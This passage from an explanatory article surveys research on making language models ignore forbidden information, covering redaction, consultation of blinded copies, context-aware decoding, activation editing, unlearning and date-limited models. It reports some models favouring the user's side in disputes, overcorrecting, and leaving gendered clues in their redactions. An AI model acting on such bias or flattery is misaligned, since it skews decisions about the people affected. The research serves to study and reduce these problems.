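Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions also partly reduced the average differences between groups, so an audit that only compared groups would have missed the problem. Some of the extra distance was a general shift towards "yes". Log odds can also exaggerate the practical effect, since a rise from 4 to 8 increases the probability of "yes" only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

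When the model received a redacted version in the same conversation, the original was still in its context. Its answers no longer differed detectably between groups, but they were still far from the blinded ones.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. Their redactions were often incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them. Qwen left them in 78% of its prompts.

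When the researchers supplied a proper redaction and the copy's answer, both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions were then closer to the blinded ones than when the models were given any instruction, and no longer differed significantly between groups.

However, the original model still made the final decision, and it had seen everything. This affected the results of a second experiment, in which the models had to take sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Making the copy's answer final would avoid this problem.

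GPT-4.1 also clearly overcorrected in the disputes. With no instruction, describing a position as the user's own raised the model's support for it by 9.3 log-odds units on average. When the model was told not to favour the user, the same description lowered its support by 5.9 units, a closure of about 164%.

Unlike people, language models have fresh copies that can be consulted. Using one takes more time and computation but does not make the model less capable.

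### What redaction leaves behind

A redacted case may still reveal what the redaction was meant to hide, as the defence argued in *Samia*. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with résumés in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names or other direct identifiers, then made 40 versions of each by keeping the qualifications the same and adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. One version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, and another Malay and volunteering at a mosque.

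Models could identify the groups with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender, where 1 means no mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone. No single detail revealed gender as clearly, but the model's gender score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was added and 0.98 when hobbies were added. Human readers did just as well when they saw all the details.

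The details also affected hiring decisions. Eighteen models compared each version with the original résumé, which had none of the added details. On average, the most favoured group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the least favoured. Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably narrow the gap.

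The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, so real résumés probably reveal less. Some details may also be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. But relevance probably doesn't explain the whole result. In a further test, four models were given résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the jobs required those languages, but all four models still chose the Chinese-associated version most often.

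An employer could also delete the languages and hobbies, but would then lose evidence of the applicant's skills. Thorough redaction can therefore remove permitted evidence too.

### Adjusting the probabilities during the answer

Redaction cannot remove what a model learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a way to reduce its influence while the model answers, called context-aware decoding. The model calculates the probabilities for the next word twice, once with the supplied document and once without it. The method then favours words that the document made more likely:

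P′(word) ∝ P(word | document, question) × [P(word | document, question) / P(word | question)]^α

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and an α of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Argentina won two football World Cups, and then receives a document listing three wins. Suppose that "two" and "three" are the only possible answers. Without the document, the model gives "two" a probability of 90% and "three" 10%. With it, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so the model would still usually answer "two". With α = 1, the calculation is:

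- "two": 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4
- "three": 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6

Dividing each by their total of 2.0 gives 20% for "two" and 80% for "three".

In a 2023 test, researchers replaced the correct name in each document with a different one. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with the new method.

The adjustment works badly on some later models. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60% to 22% on ordinary questions with correct documents. It can go too far even when the document and the model's memory agree. For example, it shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and made another model copy whole sentences from the document. The test counted overlong answers as wrong even if they contained the right one, but scores on a more lenient measure,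 word overlap, also fell by more than half.

Later methods vary the strength of the adjustment. AdaCAD, from 2025, makes α larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it harmed results much less than the original method did, but it beat ordinary decoding on average for only one of four models, and only slightly. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts the probabilities only when it predicts that the document and the model's memory conflict.

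Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can also shift the answer towards memory. It favours the document if the model's top answer is more probable with the document than without it, and otherwise favours memory. When the document was false and the right answer was in the model's memory, this method raised accuracy from at most 5% to between 16% and 33%.

That helps a user who wants the truth, but it breaks an instruction to answer only from the document. In the World Cup example, the top answer has a probability of 60% with the document and 90% without it, so the method would give more weight to memory and raise the probability of "two" to about 64%. None of these successors is clearly better at confining a model to its documents. Newer models may also have less need for such a method, since they followed short documents closely in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

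All these methods require extra computation and access to the model's probabilities, so they do not work with services that return only text. They have no human counterpart, because a juror cannot calculate a verdict with and without the evidence and then adjust for the difference.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Another approach is to change the information inside the model as it works. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* on models that decided which job candidates to interview.

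The researchers first tested four instructions against bias, which worked in simple prompts containing little more than a résumé. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Asking for written reasoning removed the racial gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective.

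The edit relies on the fact that a model often represents a property such as race along a particular direction in its internal vectors. For each property and each layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the internal vectors for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole vector to length 1. This gives the direction u.
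3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé and answers, move every vector v to that midpoint along u: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 3 along the direction for race, so the midpoint is 2. If a word in a résumé produces a vector at 2.7, the edit moves it back by 0.7 to the midpoint. The part of the vector perpendicular to this direction stays the same.

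The edit reduced bias in every scenario tested, usually to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a résumé had no revealing name but mentioned a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the directions using other texts. This is an advantage over redaction, which would require finding and removing every such clue.

Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four open models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. After a cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero, the Gemma 3 models could not give valid answers.

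Small gaps between groups do not prove that each candidate got the decision a blinded model would have made. The midpoint between two groups may differ from how the model represents a person whose race the text does not reveal. The method also needs a property that many texts share, such as race or gender. A particular confession is not such a property, and Ding's attempt to edit out individual withdrawn statements mostly failed.

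This kind of edit requires access to the model's internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. Nobody can make a similar edit to a juror's mind.

### Training a model to prefer documents or to forget

Developers can also change the model's weights, for example by training it further (fine-tuning) on documents that contradict what it has learned, with each document's answer marked as correct. Jiang and colleagues list fine-tuning models to be faithful to the context as one of the main existing remedies.

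Shi and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a large difference. With ordinary decoding, two FLAN-T5 models gave the altered document's answer 71% and 73% of the time, compared with 10% to 19% for six other models. FLAN-T5's training had included the original versions of these questions with their documents. But the models also differed in other ways, and that training did not specifically teach FLAN-T5 to accept altered facts.

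Even if fine-tuning of this kind works, a model trained to rely on documents over its memory will repeat more of the documents' mistakes. The fine-tuning also leaves old knowledge, such as an election result, in the weights. People can practise following a source too, but courts do not train jurors on hundreds of cases.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from the model. The usual method trains the model to give lower probabilities to answers it should forget, while keeping its answers to other questions the same. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from scientific papers, some of them retracted. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about each claim, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both.

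| Model and subject | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | Questions used in training | 94% | 58% |
| | Reworded questions | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | Questions used in training | 72% | 27% |
| | Reworded questions | 56% | 15% |
| | MMLU | 65% | 47% |

The first model became worse at the questions used in training but still knew the claims, which resembles surface compliance. The second model's forgetting extended to the reworded questions, but its MMLU score fell by 18 points. The two rows differ in unlearning method, model and subject, but together they show how hard it is to make a claim inaccessible without damaging unrelated knowledge.

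An election result would probably be harder to remove from a language model than a claim from one paper, because so many later texts depend on it. A court cannot make a juror forget a particular fact, although people do forget things on their own.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The most thorough way to keep a model from knowing about later events is to train it only on text from before the cutoff. Researchers have built several families of such models for finance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TiMaGPT, with twelve models whose cutoffs run from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The paper itself describes a similar project for Polish text from before 1918.

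The cutoff has to cover every stage of training. If a developer trains a model on old text and then uses modern conversations to teach it to follow instructions, those conversations may give it later knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the same cutoff to both stages.

These models avoid the failure of date instructions, but the ones tested so far know very little. Qian and colleagues tested eleven models from three families on FinDendro's economic facts. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% for facts from both before and after the cutoffs, close to the 27% expected from guessing, so the models showed no sign of knowing facts from either period.

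Larger models trained on historical text do better. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 43% on an easy science test, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, scored 56%.

Some of the gap between old and modern models comes from the tests' modern language. On a test of everyday reasoning, TypewriterLM scored 36% and Qwen3-4B 66%, even after the researchers removed questions about modern subjects. When they rewrote questions in an older style, TypewriterLM scored 40% and Qwen3-4B 54%.

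Later knowledge can still leak in. Information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act reached TypewriterLM because library records for some journals gave the year a series began instead of the year each volume appeared. Such leaks were rare, with the model correctly describing and dating at most 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But it managed only 6% of those before it, so it might have learned more about later events than the test showed.

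A date-limited model also does not solve the original problem of testing a new model's forecasts on old events. A researcher cannot learn how well GPT-6.2 Astra forecasts elections by testing a much weaker model trained on older text. The human counterpart of a date-limited model is a juror who has never heard of the case, but courts can often find one who is as capable as other jurors.
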